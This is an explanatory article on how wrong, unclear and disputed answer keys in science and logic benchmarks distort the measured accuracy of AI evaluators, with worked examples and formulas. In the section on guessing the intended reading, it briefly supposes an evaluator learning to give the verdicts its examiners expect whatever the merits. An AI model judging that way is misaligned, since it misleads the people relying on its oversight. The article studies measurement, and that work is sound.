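# Wrong and ambiguous answer keys in tests of AI evaluators on science and logic questions

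## How evaluators are scored against answer keys

An AI evaluator is a model that decides whether an answer is right, or which of two answers is better. Developers use evaluators to grade and rank other models, to supply the reward signal during training, and to pick the best of several candidate answers. Judges, verifiers, reward models and critics are all evaluators; a critic also states what the error is. Evaluators make mistakes too, so their accuracy has to be measured, usually by running them on benchmark questions and counting how often they agree with the answer key. Answer keys also contain mistakes, so a correct judgment can be scored as an error.

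A benchmark is a standard set of test questions with a fixed way of scoring the replies. In a multiple-choice benchmark, each item has a question, several options and a keyed answer, which is the option recorded as correct. The other options are called distractors. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues designed MMLU, one of the best-known multiple-choice benchmarks, to be simple to score (*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, 2020). Graduate and undergraduate students collected its 15,908 questions, which cover 57 subjects, by hand from free online sources, such as practice papers for graduate-school and medical-licensing exams, so the keyed answers are largely the ones that came with the questions.

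Answer keys also come from other sources. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) audited 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Four came from student exams and five from crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. A model generated one, experts and a model together produced another, and the researchers who published the last one wrote it. In a wider survey of 39 such datasets, 23% reported no quality control.

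Answer keys are attractive mostly for practical reasons. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) write in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that grading multiple choice is fast, objective and easy to automate, while human experts are slow and expensive. Grading a free-text reply means deciding whether it belongs to the set of all correct replies, which is very large because the same answer can be worded in many ways. In multiple choice, that set contains only one option.

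Another reason to score evaluators against answer keys is that the obvious alternative is to compare their verdicts with human opinion. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) point out in *JudgeBench* that on hard problems people may favour the longer or more plausible response over the correct one. A key seems to avoid relying on opinion, but it is objective only in the sense that two people who apply it to the same answer will give the same mark, whether or not the key is right.

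### From question to score

Here is an invented chemistry item: "How many moles of sodium hydroxide will completely neutralise 0.5 moles of sulfuric acid?" The options are (A) 0.25, (B) 0.5, (C) 1.0 and (D) 2.0. Each molecule of sulfuric acid gives up two protons and each hydroxide ion takes one, so the answer is C.

Suppose a solver, meaning the model or person answering the question, picks C. A short program compares that choice with the answer key and, if the key also lists C, labels the solver's answer "right". The evaluator then reads the question and the answer, often without seeing the key, and judges whether the answer is right. If it gives the verdict "right", its verdict matches the label and it earns a point.

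Now suppose that someone typed B in the key by mistake. The solver's answer, C, is still correct, but the program labels it "wrong". The evaluator still gives the verdict "right", so it loses the point. Another solver forgets the second proton and picks B, which the program labels "right". An evaluator that catches the error and gives the verdict "wrong" also loses a point.

| Solver's answer | Verdict of an evaluator that knows the chemistry | Scored against key C | Scored against key B |
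|---|---|---|---|
| C (1.0) | right | correct | error |
| B (0.5) | wrong | correct | error |
| A (0.25) or D (2.0) | wrong | correct | correct |

The faulty key causes no scoring error when the solver picks A or D, because the label "wrong" happens to be correct. An evaluator that also forgets the second proton would approve B, reject C and get full marks.

Errors in an answer key are present before the evaluator reads anything, and the scoring program can't detect them because it only compares letters. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) traced items in MMLU's college chemistry set back to their sources. Some questions that ran over several lines had been split on import, so that part of the question became option A and option D disappeared. Some exam questions originally had five options, and the cut to four had removed the correct one. In other items, the keyed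 letter differed from the answer in the source for no apparent reason. Such errors tend to persist because benchmark makers rarely revisit labels after release and later benchmarks copy them, errors included, as Land and Bikel (2026) observe in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*.

Human reviewers do not always prevent a wrong answer key from producing wrong labels. *MR-GSM8K* (2023), a test of evaluators built on school mathematics problems, automatically marks a solution incorrect if its final answer differs from the key. Annotators judge whether the reasoning is sound only when the final answer matches. Otherwise, they look for the first error. If the key is wrong, an annotator may therefore have to look for an error in a solution that has none.

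Some evaluators see the answer key. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes this as *v* = LLM(*q*, *r*, *c*), where the model receives a question *q*, a reference answer *r* and a candidate answer *c*, and returns a verdict *v* on whether the candidate is correct by the reference. Chandak and colleagues call a version of this answer matching and distinguish it from judging, in which the evaluator has to work out for itself whether the answer is true. Matching is usually easier, but a wrong key can change the evaluator's verdict as well as the score that verdict receives.

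In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to look for errors in 50 sound solutions to difficult physics questions. When the prompt presented a false answer as the known correct one, the share of solutions that the models flagged as faulty was 58 percentage points higher than when it gave the true answer. In most of the newly flagged cases, the models placed the supposed error at a step in the middle of the reasoning.

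### Three tasks for an evaluator

In the chemistry example, the evaluator sees a single answer and decides whether it is right. If right and wrong answers are equally common, guessing would be correct about half the time.

Some tests, such as JudgeBench, have evaluators choose between two answers. Tan and colleagues describe how to turn almost any benchmark with an answer key into such pairs. They have one strong model answer each question several times and grade every response against the key. They discard questions whose responses all got the same grade, and for each remaining question they pair a response graded right with one graded wrong. This produced 350 pairs, 154 of them from MMLU-Pro, a harder descendant of MMLU. Each evaluator sees every pair twice, in opposite orders, and contradictory choices count as an error.

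If the key for the sulfuric acid item gives B when the correct answer is C, the response labeled "right" in each pair is always one that answers B. If the other response answers C, the label is backwards, and an evaluator that picks the correct answer loses the point whichever response is shown first. If the other response answers A, both are wrong, but the scoring still rewards the evaluator for choosing B.

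The most demanding task is finding the faulty step in a solution. *ProcessBench* (2024) sets out the usual form of this task for mathematics. The evaluator is given a problem and a numbered solution, and returns the number of the earliest step that contains an error, or −1 if every step is correct. Only the earliest error counts, because it is hard to say whether a later step that builds on a false one is itself false. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the task to science and logic with 3,595 solutions, each labelled by majority agreement among three annotators.

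Here people supply the labels used for scoring, so the answer key affects the scores less, though it still has some effect. Sun and colleagues dropped any solution whose final answer disagreed with the key but whose reasoning the annotators found correct. This is a sensible precaution and probably removes some wrong keys from the test. But it also removes the sound solutions that went with them, which are the ones that could have shown an evaluator to be right where the key was wrong.

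Much of the scoring still relies on checking final answers against a key rather than labeling steps, partly because of the cost of labeling and partly because reviewers agree much more easily on final answers than on steps. Yeadon and colleagues had physicists label solutions and ran a separate review by language models. The two reviews agreed on whether the final answer was correct for 95.6% of the solutions that both covered, and on whether there was any error for 79.3%. When both identified a faulty step, it was the same step only 51.4% of the time.

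### Accuracy, errors caught and false alarms

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. A useless evaluator can still have high accuracy. If 80 of 100 answers are right, an evaluator that approves all 100 is 80% accurate but catches none of the 20 wrong answers.

Two other figures help distinguish an evaluator that approves every answer from one that detects errors. The share of errors caught, also called sensitivity or recall, is the fraction of wrong answers that the evaluator rejects. The false alarm rate is the fraction of right answers that it rejects. Many papers instead report specificity, which is one minus the false alarm rate. If a second evaluator rejects 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones, it catches 75% of errors with a false alarm rate of 10%. Its accuracy is 87%, only seven points higher than that of the evaluator that approves everything.

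Researchers often combine the two figures into one. Yeadon and colleagues use balanced accuracy, the plain average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 82.5% for the careful evaluator and 50% for the indiscriminate one. Sun and colleagues use the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones, which is zero for an evaluator that approves everything or rejects everything. Their separate figures showed that general-purpose language models tended to flag errors that were not there, while process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution, tended to miss real ones.

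These definitions all refer to answers that are right or wrong, but the scoring program has only the key's labels. It therefore measures apparent accuracy, the rate at which verdicts agree with those the key implies. The goal is to know true accuracy, the rate at which verdicts are right on items that have one right answer. The two match only to the extent that the key is correct. False alarm counts depend on the key in the same way. Under the faulty key in the chemistry example, the program counts a justified objection to answer B as a false alarm and approval of the correct answer C as a missed error.

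### The key as a confound

A confound is something other than what is being measured that also affects the result. If patients who take a new drug are also younger than those who don't, age is a confound, because either the drug or their age could explain a better recovery. An evaluator's score is meant to measure how well it judges answers, but wrong or ambiguous entries in the answer key also affect the score.

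Balepur and colleagues describe flaws in multiple-choice items as noise unrelated to the skills under test, but these flaws are not spread evenly across questions. Gema and colleagues judged MMLU's high-school chemistry almost completely correct and found many faulty items in its college chemistry. If an evaluator scores lower on the college set, it may be worse at judging harder chemistry, or the college set may have a worse key, and the score alone does not distinguish between these explanations. Evenly spread flaws would be less of a problem, because they would blur every comparison without favouring a particular explanation. Faults in a benchmark can have a considerable effect. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions, reports that auditors of three physics benchmarks attributed 148 of 152 audited cases to the benchmark or its grader and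 only four to the model.

The main experiment by Yeadon and colleagues has a related confound. Eight models checked 237 physics solutions, with and without a reference answer that the prompt certified as correct. The certified answer raised their mean balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796, but the improvement in catching errors appeared only on solutions with a wrong final answer, where the share of errors caught rose by about 30 percentage points. There was no evidence of improvement on solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning (the estimate was a drop of 8 points, with an interval from −20 to +3, based on only 24 solutions). The score combines two abilities, checking an argument and comparing its conclusion with a given answer, so a gain in the second can be mistaken for a gain in the first. The researchers also had to fix the answer key before they began, because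 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense.

This matters most in research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to let people supervise AI systems whose answers they cannot easily check. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) lists several proposals, such as having a critic model point out flaws to a human judge, or having two models debate in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers test these methods on questions that specialists can answer but the judge cannot, so that the experimenter has a key against which to score the judge's decisions. Recchia and colleagues note that most of these studies score only whether the judge reached the correct yes-or-no decision, because expert labels for the errors themselves are so expensive.

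According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPQA consists of 448 four-option questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote so that skilled outsiders would mostly fail them even with a search engine. *Safetywashing* (2024) quotes GPQA's creators as hoping that this difficulty "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments".

The same difficulty makes a wrong key hard to spot. If a judge, with a critic's help, chooses an answer that differs from the key, the critic may have misled the judge, which is the failure the experiment is meant to detect. But the critic may also have been right, in which case the method worked as intended. The score is the same either way, so someone has to go back to the specialists to find out which happened.

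## Wrong keys, unclear questions and disputed answers

In the sulfuric acid item, one option is right but the key gives another, so changing the letter in the key fixes it. That doesn't work for many other defective items. Their wording may support two answers, or the wording may be clear but experts disagree about the answer. A good evaluator can lose points on any of these items.

### Definitions

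To distinguish the faults a question can have, let *k* be its keyed answer and let *A*(*r*) be the set of answers that are right under a reading *r*. The question is sound if *A*(*r*) = {*k*} for every reading that a competent reader could defend.

An item has a wrong key if every defensible reading gives the same single answer and that answer is not *k*. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, mention an MMLU clinical knowledge item whose keyed answer is that blood lactate falls during high-intensity exercise. Lactate rises, and the question needs no change.

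A question is unclear if two defensible readings lead to different answers. Yeadon and colleagues found an example in HLE, a very difficult benchmark of 2,500 questions that Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe in *Humanity's Last Exam*. The question applies Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a material to the number of loading cycles it survives, and the calculation needs a maximum number of cycles. The reference answer assumes 10⁷, but 10⁶ is equally standard, so a solver can reason correctly and get a different answer.

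Biology has similar cases. *BIXBench*, a test of data analysis, asked about "KEGG enrichment", meaning whether the genes in an experiment cluster in known biological pathways. According to *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), two standard methods fit that phrase. One starts from a list of selected genes and the other from a ranking of all the genes, so the two methods can give different results. Experts fixed the question by rewording it.

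An answer is disputed if the question's wording allows only one reading but competent experts or reputable sources answer it differently. In the notation, nobody can yet say with authority what *A*(*r*) contains. Gema and colleagues found an example in an MMLU item about how corrupt people thought Ethiopia's political parties were in 2013. Figures from Our World in Data seemed to confirm the key, but Transparency International's survey contradicted it. In MedQA, which draws on medical board exams, physicians working with Truong and colleagues found options so similar that choosing between them became a debate about best practice.

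A multiple-choice item can also have no right option, if *A*(*r*) is empty, or several, if *A*(*r*) contains more than one. Truong and colleagues reproduce a Thai exam question that asks how many nouns a passage contains. The answer is seven, which is not among the options. Option 4 reads "three", probably because the scanning software confused two Thai numerals that look alike.

A grading fault occurs when the question and key are both sound but the scorer rejects an answer that means the same as the key. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* gives an example. A problem asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls when a fourth ball of weight *P* rests on top. The key is √6*P*/18, and a model answered *P*/(3√6). Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the key, yet the benchmark's automatic scorer gave it zero. An evaluator that approves this answer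 will disagree with the benchmark's label even though the key is right.

Comparing letters mostly avoids grading faults, but many tests of evaluators use free-form answers, where these faults can be common. In the same physics audit, experts reviewed 56 cases from PHYBench, the source of the rope problem, and 40 were grading faults.

### Two ways to classify the faults

Gema and colleagues worked out their classification while re-annotating 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject. They call the result MMLU-Redux. Annotators go through a fixed series of checks:

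- Is the question clear? If it has bad grammar, lacks information or refers to an earlier question, it is type 1a, bad question clarity.
- Are the options clear? Options that are garbled, too similar or irrelevant make the item type 1b, bad options clarity.
- Does exactly one option answer the question? If none does, the item is type 2a, no correct answer. If more than one does, it is type 2b, multiple correct answers.
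- Does the key match the right option? If not, the item is type 2c, wrong ground truth.

Truong and colleagues use only three categories: ambiguous questions, incorrect answer keys and grading issues. Their work is mainly about finding suspect items from patterns in models' responses, and the categories describe the problems experts found in those items.

| Fault | Gema and colleagues | Truong and colleagues |
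|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | 2c | incorrect answer key |
| Unclear question | 1a, or 1b if the options cause it | ambiguous question |
| No right option | 2a | no separate category |
| Several right options | 2b | no separate category |
| Disputed answer | no category | no category |
| Grading fault | no category | grading issue |

MMLU-Redux has categories for faults in questions and keys, but none for faults in how a program scored particular answers. Truong and colleagues judged about 30 of the first 100 questions in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, to be invalid, and attributed 93.3% of those to grading. In one, which asks what Peter paid for popsicles and ice cream bars, the scorer accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". An auditor using the MMLU-Redux categories would pass nearly all of these invalid questions and report a much lower defect rate.

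A fixed series of checks also labels each item only by the first check it fails. If a question is unclear and its key is wrong on any reading, the annotator records 1a and the wrong key is not counted. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by labelling the problem, the final answer and the written solution separately, using 19 types of defect across the three. Items with multiple faults are not rare. *BIXBench*'s experts revised 17 questions in a sample of 50, and *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* divides these revisions into 24 separate issues, with three issues in each of two questions.

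Annotators agree on the labels more in some subjects than in others. Gema and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On whether an item had any error, kappa was 1.0 in formal logic and 0.95 in college chemistry, but 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. Kappa for the exact type of error was almost the same. So annotators who agree that an item has an error usually agree on its type, and they disagree more about whether there is an error at all, at least in subjects where they have to look up the answer instead of deriving it.

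Neither classification has a category for disputed answers. An annotator who meets one has to call it a wrong key, call it ambiguous or let it pass. Zhai and colleagues come closer with a set of 689 "uncertain" items, which they publish with a note on the expertise each would need. But the set includes items that the reviewers lacked the knowledge or references to check, as well as items where experts disagree. Some of the items they couldn't check may have correct keys.

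It is also unclear how much disagreement makes an answer disputed. Phan and colleagues, who treat contested HLE items as cases of expert disagreement, report that the disagreement rate on one set of biology, chemistry and health questions rises from about 18% to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough. A dissenting expert may also be wrong. One of GPQA's creators wrote in a post on an NYU site that in a quarter of the cases where an expert validator's answer differed from the question writer's, the validator later described having made a mistake. An answer should count as disputed only if the experts still disagree after exchanging reasons.

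### Hard cases

The same NYU post discusses a GPQA question with a real error in it that experts could nevertheless answer. It concerns a quantum channel, a rule that turns one quantum state, written as a matrix ρ, into another. Physicists often express such a rule with a set of matrices called Kraus operators:

*E*(ρ) = Σ *A*ᵢρ*A*ᵢ†, where Σ *A*ᵢ†*A*ᵢ = *I*

The completeness condition makes the probabilities add up to one. The question wrongly refers to the Kraus operators of a *state*, when Kraus operators belong to channels. One expert validator explained this error in detail. The coefficient of one operator was also wrong. Even so, the other validator agreed with the writer's answer and noted that a solver could reach it by eliminating options that fail conditions such as completeness. A physicist who contacted the creators after release also found the keyed answer correct.

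By the definitions above, this question does not count as unclear, because the literal reading makes no sense, so no competent reader would defend it, and the sensible reading leads to the key. An MMLU-Redux annotator would probably still mark it 1a. Both judgments are reasonable, since the wording needs repair but the label is fit for scoring verdicts on the chosen option. Without the options, though, a solver could not eliminate anything and might carry the faulty coefficient into the answer. A critic model would be correct to object to the phrase "Kraus operators of the state", but a test that scores only final verdicts could count the objection as a false alarm.

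HLE's question about the rarest noble gas is harder to classify. It asks which noble gas made up the smallest share of all matter on Earth in 2002, and the key is oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, criticized the question in a 2025 audit of HLE's biology and chemistry questions. Researchers have made only five atoms of oganesson and have measured none of its properties. It should be a solid in theory, and some chemists doubt that it is unreactive enough to be noble. Published tables of noble gases on Earth omit it.

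The problem here is probably an unclear question. It can look like a wrong key, with radon as the natural replacement, or like a dispute, since chemists don't know how oganesson would behave. But "noble gas" can mean any element in group 18 of the periodic table, or an unreactive element that is in fact a gas. "Terrestrial matter" may or may not include a few atoms that existed briefly in a laboratory. A reader who takes the broad sense of both terms gets oganesson, and one who takes the narrow sense of either gets radon. Clearer wording would settle the answer, but new measurements would not, because a reader who goes by the periodic table would not care whether oganesson is solid.

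Another item from FutureHouse's audit asks for the beyond-use date of a single-dose ampule, meaning how long a pharmacist may use it after opening it in a sterile environment. The key is one hour, for which the question writer cited a chapter of the United States Pharmacopeia. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the same chapter and concluded that the one-hour limit covers vials but not ampules, which the pharmacist must use at once. The experts disagree about what a published rule requires, which can be checked. If FutureHouse read the chapter correctly, the key is wrong. The item would count as disputed only if pharmacists still disagreed after reading the chapter. A careful version of the question would also name the edition, since publishers revise such standards.

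One question in the audit asks what adult snakeflies have been recorded eating. The key is nectar, and the question's writer referred to several papers. FutureHouse found no good source for this, and a study of the stomach contents of snakeflies and related insects had found aphids and some pollen but no nectar. Because the question is about recorded observations, a single obscure one would make the key correct, and a failed search can't rule that out. "Disputed" seems the fairest description until someone produces such a record.

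The best-documented example comes from an exam for people, India's medical entrance exam NEET-UG, which about 2.33 million candidates sat in May 2024. One physics question gave two statements and asked which were correct. Statement I was that atoms are neutral because they contain equal positive and negative charges. Statement II was that atoms of each element are stable and emit a characteristic spectrum. The exam agency's original key was option 4, that only Statement I is correct. Statement II is indeed false as a general claim, because the atoms of radioactive elements are not stable.

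The news site The South First reported 13,373 challenges to this answer. An older edition of the standard school textbook supported option 2, that both statements are correct, and the agency decided to accept either option. Other candidates went to court. The judges asked the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi for an opinion, and a day later a panel of three physicists chose option 4. In its order of 23 July, *Vanshika Yadav Versus Union of India and Others* (2024), the Supreme Court of India accepted the panel's answer and told the agency to revise every candidate's result. Candidates gained four marks for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer, so the score of anyone who had chosen option 2 fell by five marks.

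Chief Justice Chandrachud (2024), in *Vanshika Yadav Versus Union of India & Ors*, set out the reasons in August. The petitioners had cited a precedent for deleting ambiguous questions, but the court found no flaw in this one. The trouble came from an outdated book. Options 2 and 4 also contradict each other, so both cannot be right. That argument holds if the question has only one reading. If it had two, accepting both options could be fair, because each would be right under its own reading. One could try to defend option 2 this way, by taking "stable" to mean that electrons do not spiral into the nucleus, as it does in discussions of early atomic models. The court did not consider this, and the panel saw no need for a second answer. On the court's finding, the original key was right, and the agency's concession made a sound item defective.

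Auditors can misclassify items too. Zhai and colleagues describe an HLE question on speculative decoding, a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question asks for the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both parts. The original answer was slightly below 1, because graphics chips round numbers differently in the two roles. The auditors changed it to exactly 1, which follows from the algorithm's formula:

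*r* = min(1, *P*(target)/*P*(draft)) = 1

The auditors labelled this an incorrect answer, but an engineer who measured the rate on real hardware could well find the original value. They may have been right to choose the theoretical reading, but an evaluator that prefers the practical one will now lose the point instead.

A logic item in MMLU raises the same doubt. Its key accepts (*F* ∧ *L*) ∧ ¬*C* and rejects *F* ∧ *L* ∧ ¬*C*. Gema and colleagues object that the formulas are clearly equivalent, and they are indeed true in exactly the same cases. However, some textbooks allow "∧" to join only two formulas at a time, and under that rule the version without brackets is not a formula. If the source used such a rule, the key was right there, but it is indefensible in MMLU, where the question appears without the rule.

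### What a fair verdict requires

A wrong key is the easiest fault to fix. It requires correcting the key and recomputing every label derived from it, including labels on pairs of answers. The evaluator's old verdicts remain usable because the question and the solver's answer have not changed. The same holds for a grading fault, except that the scorer must be corrected instead of the key. If an item has no right option, an evaluator can still earn credit for rejecting each option, but it cannot sensibly choose the better of two.

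When a question is unclear, the benchmark's makers can accept several answers, rewrite the question or drop it. For the Basquin item, a fair scorer would count both the 10⁶ and 10⁷ answers as right. That works when the evaluator judges one answer at a time. If the evaluator has to choose between the two, there is no correct choice, so the makers have to drop the pair.

Rewriting an unclear question keeps it in the test but requires an expert. In the physics audit, the auditor repaired a question about the energy of the lowest state in the Kitaev honeycomb model, a model of interacting magnetic spins on a lattice. The question set the interaction strength to 1 without stating whether that number multiplies Pauli operators or spin operators. A spin operator is half a Pauli operator, and the energy involves products of two, so the possible answers differ by a factor of four. The auditor added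 the missing formula to the question. The experts repaired 29 of the 50 questions in one condensed matter physics benchmark in this way and dropped only one. However, a rewritten question needs new answers and verdicts, because the evaluator judged answers to the old wording.

Disputed answers may have no label that deserves to be scored. A vote of experts produces a label, but if three out of five specialists favour an answer, an evaluator that sides with the other two has not shown poor judgment. Rewording a question can make its answer clear but change what it tests. Asking what Transparency International's survey found about Ethiopian parties, for example, would turn the item into a question about a document. Zhai and colleagues permit only repairs that keep what the item was meant to test, and they put the remaining items in the uncertain set. An evaluator's best response might be to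 report that experts disagree, but a test that allows only "right" and "wrong" cannot credit it.

### Guessing the intended reading

One objection to all this care is that a reliable evaluator should cope with imperfect questions, as exam candidates do when they ask themselves what the examiner meant. The GPQA creator expresses some sympathy with this view in a post, arguing that once a model's score passes the rate at which experts agree with the key, further gains come largely from predicting question writers' mistakes. The post describes this as an interesting task in itself, because understanding other people's mistakes is useful in many fields.

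Predicting the answer key is still a different skill from judging whether an answer is right. If two evaluators know the same physics but one has read more papers that use 10⁷ cycles, that one will do better on the Basquin item only because it shares a habit with the question writer. Rewarding this skill is also risky if the evaluator is supposed to supervise other models, because it could learn to give the verdict its examiners expect, whatever the merits of the answer.

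The reply has limits, because an evaluator that rejected every answer to a badly phrased question would be useless. The Kraus operator question shows that knowing a subject includes reading its questions with some charity. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* uses a workable rule, counting a missing assumption as a fault in the question only if the answer depends on it and a reader cannot infer it unambiguously from the text. Zhai and colleagues similarly let a question leave out conventions that are standard in its field. An evaluator should therefore supply a convention that every specialist would use, but it should not lose marks for failing to choose between two plausible ones.

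Reading a question charitably also does not mean accepting an answer to a different question. In an HLE physics problem that passed the audit, a model correctly found three symmetry factors, 48, 16 and 128. The question asked for their sum, 192, but in all four attempts the model added their reciprocals. An evaluator should reject that answer.

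## How a faulty key changes an evaluator's measured accuracy

The effect of a wrong key is easier to calculate than that of the other faults, because the item still has one right answer and every label derived from the key is either true or false. A false label, also called a flipped label, marks a right answer as wrong or a wrong answer as right. A small share of flipped labels lowers an evaluator's overall measured accuracy by a few points, but it can more than halve the share of errors the evaluator appears to catch.

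### Independent errors

Suppose an evaluator with true accuracy *A* gives verdicts of "right" or "wrong" on a set of answers, and a share *e* of the labels are flipped. Suppose also that the two kinds of error are independent, so that the evaluator is no more and no less likely to err where a label is flipped. Its verdict then agrees with the label in two situations. Either both are correct, with probability *A*(1 − *e*), or both are incorrect, with probability (1 − *A*)*e*. In the second case they have to agree, because there are only two possible verdicts. Adding the two gives

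apparent accuracy = *A*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *A*)*e* = *e* + *A*(1 − 2*e*)

If 6.5% of labels are flipped, a perfect evaluator scores 93.5%. One with a true accuracy of 95% scores 89.2%, and one at 90% scores 84.8%. The 5-point gap between the last two shrinks to 4.35 points, because the formula multiplies every difference by 1 − 2*e*, here 0.87. The same formula applies when an evaluator chooses between two answers, if *e* is the share of pairs with reversed labels.

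Flipped labels pull scores towards 50%, so better evaluators lose more. The perfect evaluator loses 6.5 points and the one at 90% loses 5.2, while one that tosses a coin stays at 50%. An evaluator that is wrong more often than right would gain. Because the change varies with the evaluator's accuracy, a reader can't ignore it when comparing scores.

A fallible judge distorts solvers' measured accuracy in a similar way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. On average, this judge overstates the accuracy of solvers below 75% and understates that of solvers above it. The threshold is above 50% because the judge is more likely to approve a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

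### From wrong keys to flipped labels

In the formula, *e* is the share of labels that are wrong, whereas audits usually report *w*, the share of items with a wrong key. The two differ because a wrong key flips the labels of only two options, the keyed one and the right one, as in the sulfuric acid item.

The number of labels that a wrong key flips depends on which answers the evaluator judges. Some tests balance correct and incorrect answers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) studies judges on VerifyBench, a set of reasoning questions with one correct and one incorrect response each. A four-option multiple-choice test could do the same by pairing the answer that matches the key with one of the other three, chosen at random. If the key is wrong, the first answer's label is always flipped, while the second's is flipped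 only if the random draw picks the right option, which happens one time in three. On average, a wrong key therefore flips (1 + 1/3)/2, or two thirds, of an item's labels. If 6% of keys are wrong, 4% of labels are flipped and a perfect evaluator scores 96%.

Other tests take a single answer per item from a solver. Let *s* be the solver's true accuracy, and assume that it is the same on items with good and bad keys. On an item with a wrong key, the label flips if the solver picks the right option, or if it errs and happens to pick the keyed one. If its errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, then

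*e* = *w*(*s* + (1 − *s*)/3) = *w*(1 + 2*s*)/3

The same faulty answer key produces more wrong labels when the solver is more accurate. If the solver guesses at random, *s* is 0.25 and a wrong key flips half the labels. If the solver is right 95% of the time, a wrong key flips 97% of them.

In practice, a solver's errors are rarely spread evenly across the wrong options. If the question writer fell for a tempting distractor and marked it as correct, a solver that errs will probably choose it more than a third of the time. That would flip more labels for a weak solver but make little difference for a strong one, which seldom errs.

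### A perfect critic on 1,000 answers

A hypothetical solver answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly on a benchmark where 6% of the keys are wrong. It correctly answers 57 of the 60 questions with wrong keys, but the scoring program marks all 57 answers wrong. It gets the other three wrong, and one of those answers should match the key and be marked right. On the 940 questions with correct keys, it gets 893 right and 47 wrong.

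| | Labelled "right" | Labelled "wrong" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 893 | 57 | 950 |
| Answers that are wrong | 1 | 49 | 50 |
| Total | 894 | 106 | 1,000 |

A perfect critic rejects the 50 wrong answers and approves the other 950. Its verdicts match the labels on 893 + 49 = 942 answers, so its measured accuracy is a respectable 94.2%. But the program labels 106 answers wrong, and the critic rejected only 49 of those, so its measured rate of catching errors is 46% even though it caught every real error.

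Wrong keys cause only 6% of the right answers to be labelled "wrong", but those 57 answers outnumber the 49 with that label that really are wrong. The false alarm rate barely changes, because only one of the 894 answers labelled "right" is really wrong.

These figures would mislead a developer, because they make the critic appear to miss more than half of all errors while almost never objecting without cause. The developer would naturally train it to object more often, but it already objects to every wrong answer, so any new objections would be false alarms.

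Changing the solver while keeping 6% of keys wrong gives the following results for the same perfect critic.

| Solver's true accuracy | Answers labelled "wrong", per 1,000 | Of these, really right | Errors the critic appears to catch | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 428 | 36 | 92% | 95.6% |
| 80% | 244 | 48 | 80% | 94.8% |
| 90% | 152 | 54 | 64% | 94.4% |
| 95% | 106 | 57 | 46% | 94.2% |
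| 99% | 69 | 59 | 14% | 94.0% |

As the solver improves, real errors become rare, while the number of right answers labelled "wrong" rises towards 60. The measured share of errors caught falls sharply, although the critic and the key stay the same, and overall accuracy barely changes. Two papers that test equally good critics on the same benchmark could therefore report very different abilities if one used last year's solver and the other used this year's.

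Faulty reference labels cause the same problem in other fields. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) works through an example with 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive, and a classifier that is right 80% of the time on both positives and negatives. Independent errors in 10% of the reference labels lower its apparent accuracy to 74%, as the formula predicts (0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8). The share of positives it appears to find falls from 80% to 50%, because 90 of the 900 negatives are now labeled positive, as many as the real positives that kept their label. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* likewise finds, in simulations of medical tests, that the usual method often underestimates sensitivity when a disease is rare. The same concern applies to a critic of a strong solver, because the solver makes few errors.

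Audits of solvers show that benchmark faults can cause many of the apparent errors. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, ran models on samples from fifteen older benchmarks and inspected by hand every question that at least one leading model missed. They corrected the wrong keys and removed the badly written questions. On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, the models had averaged 18.8 errors on 300 questions, and only 4.3 remained after the clean-up. By their estimate, faults in the benchmark had caused 77% of the apparent errors on SVAMP and 48% on GSM8K. The figure was only 5% on MMLU's high-school mathematics, because just two of the 270 sampled questions were bad and the models of January 2025 still made many real mistakes on the rest.

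Harder questions do not necessarily help, because their keys may be worse. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* audited physics benchmarks, including 98 HLE physics questions on which every attempt by a strong solver was marked wrong. Experts traced 86 of these cases to the question or its reference answer, four to the grader and eight to the solver. These questions ask for a final answer instead of a choice among options, and a defective question does not prove that the solver's answer was right. Still, a critic tested on those 98 answers would see only eight that the experts clearly blamed on the solver.

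### Bias and sampling error

A test score also varies by chance, because a different draw of questions would have given a slightly different score. This sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. The distortion from flipped labels is a bias that pushes the score in the same direction in every sample, and adding questions doesn't reduce it.

A larger test with the same rate of wrong keys makes the measured accuracy look more certain without making it more correct. For the perfect critic in the example, 1,000 answers give a 95% confidence interval for accuracy of about 92.8% to 95.6%, and 100,000 answers narrow it to between 94.1% and 94.3%. Both intervals miss the true value of 100%. The interval for errors caught narrows from roughly 37% to 56% down to 45% to 47%, and it also misses the true value.

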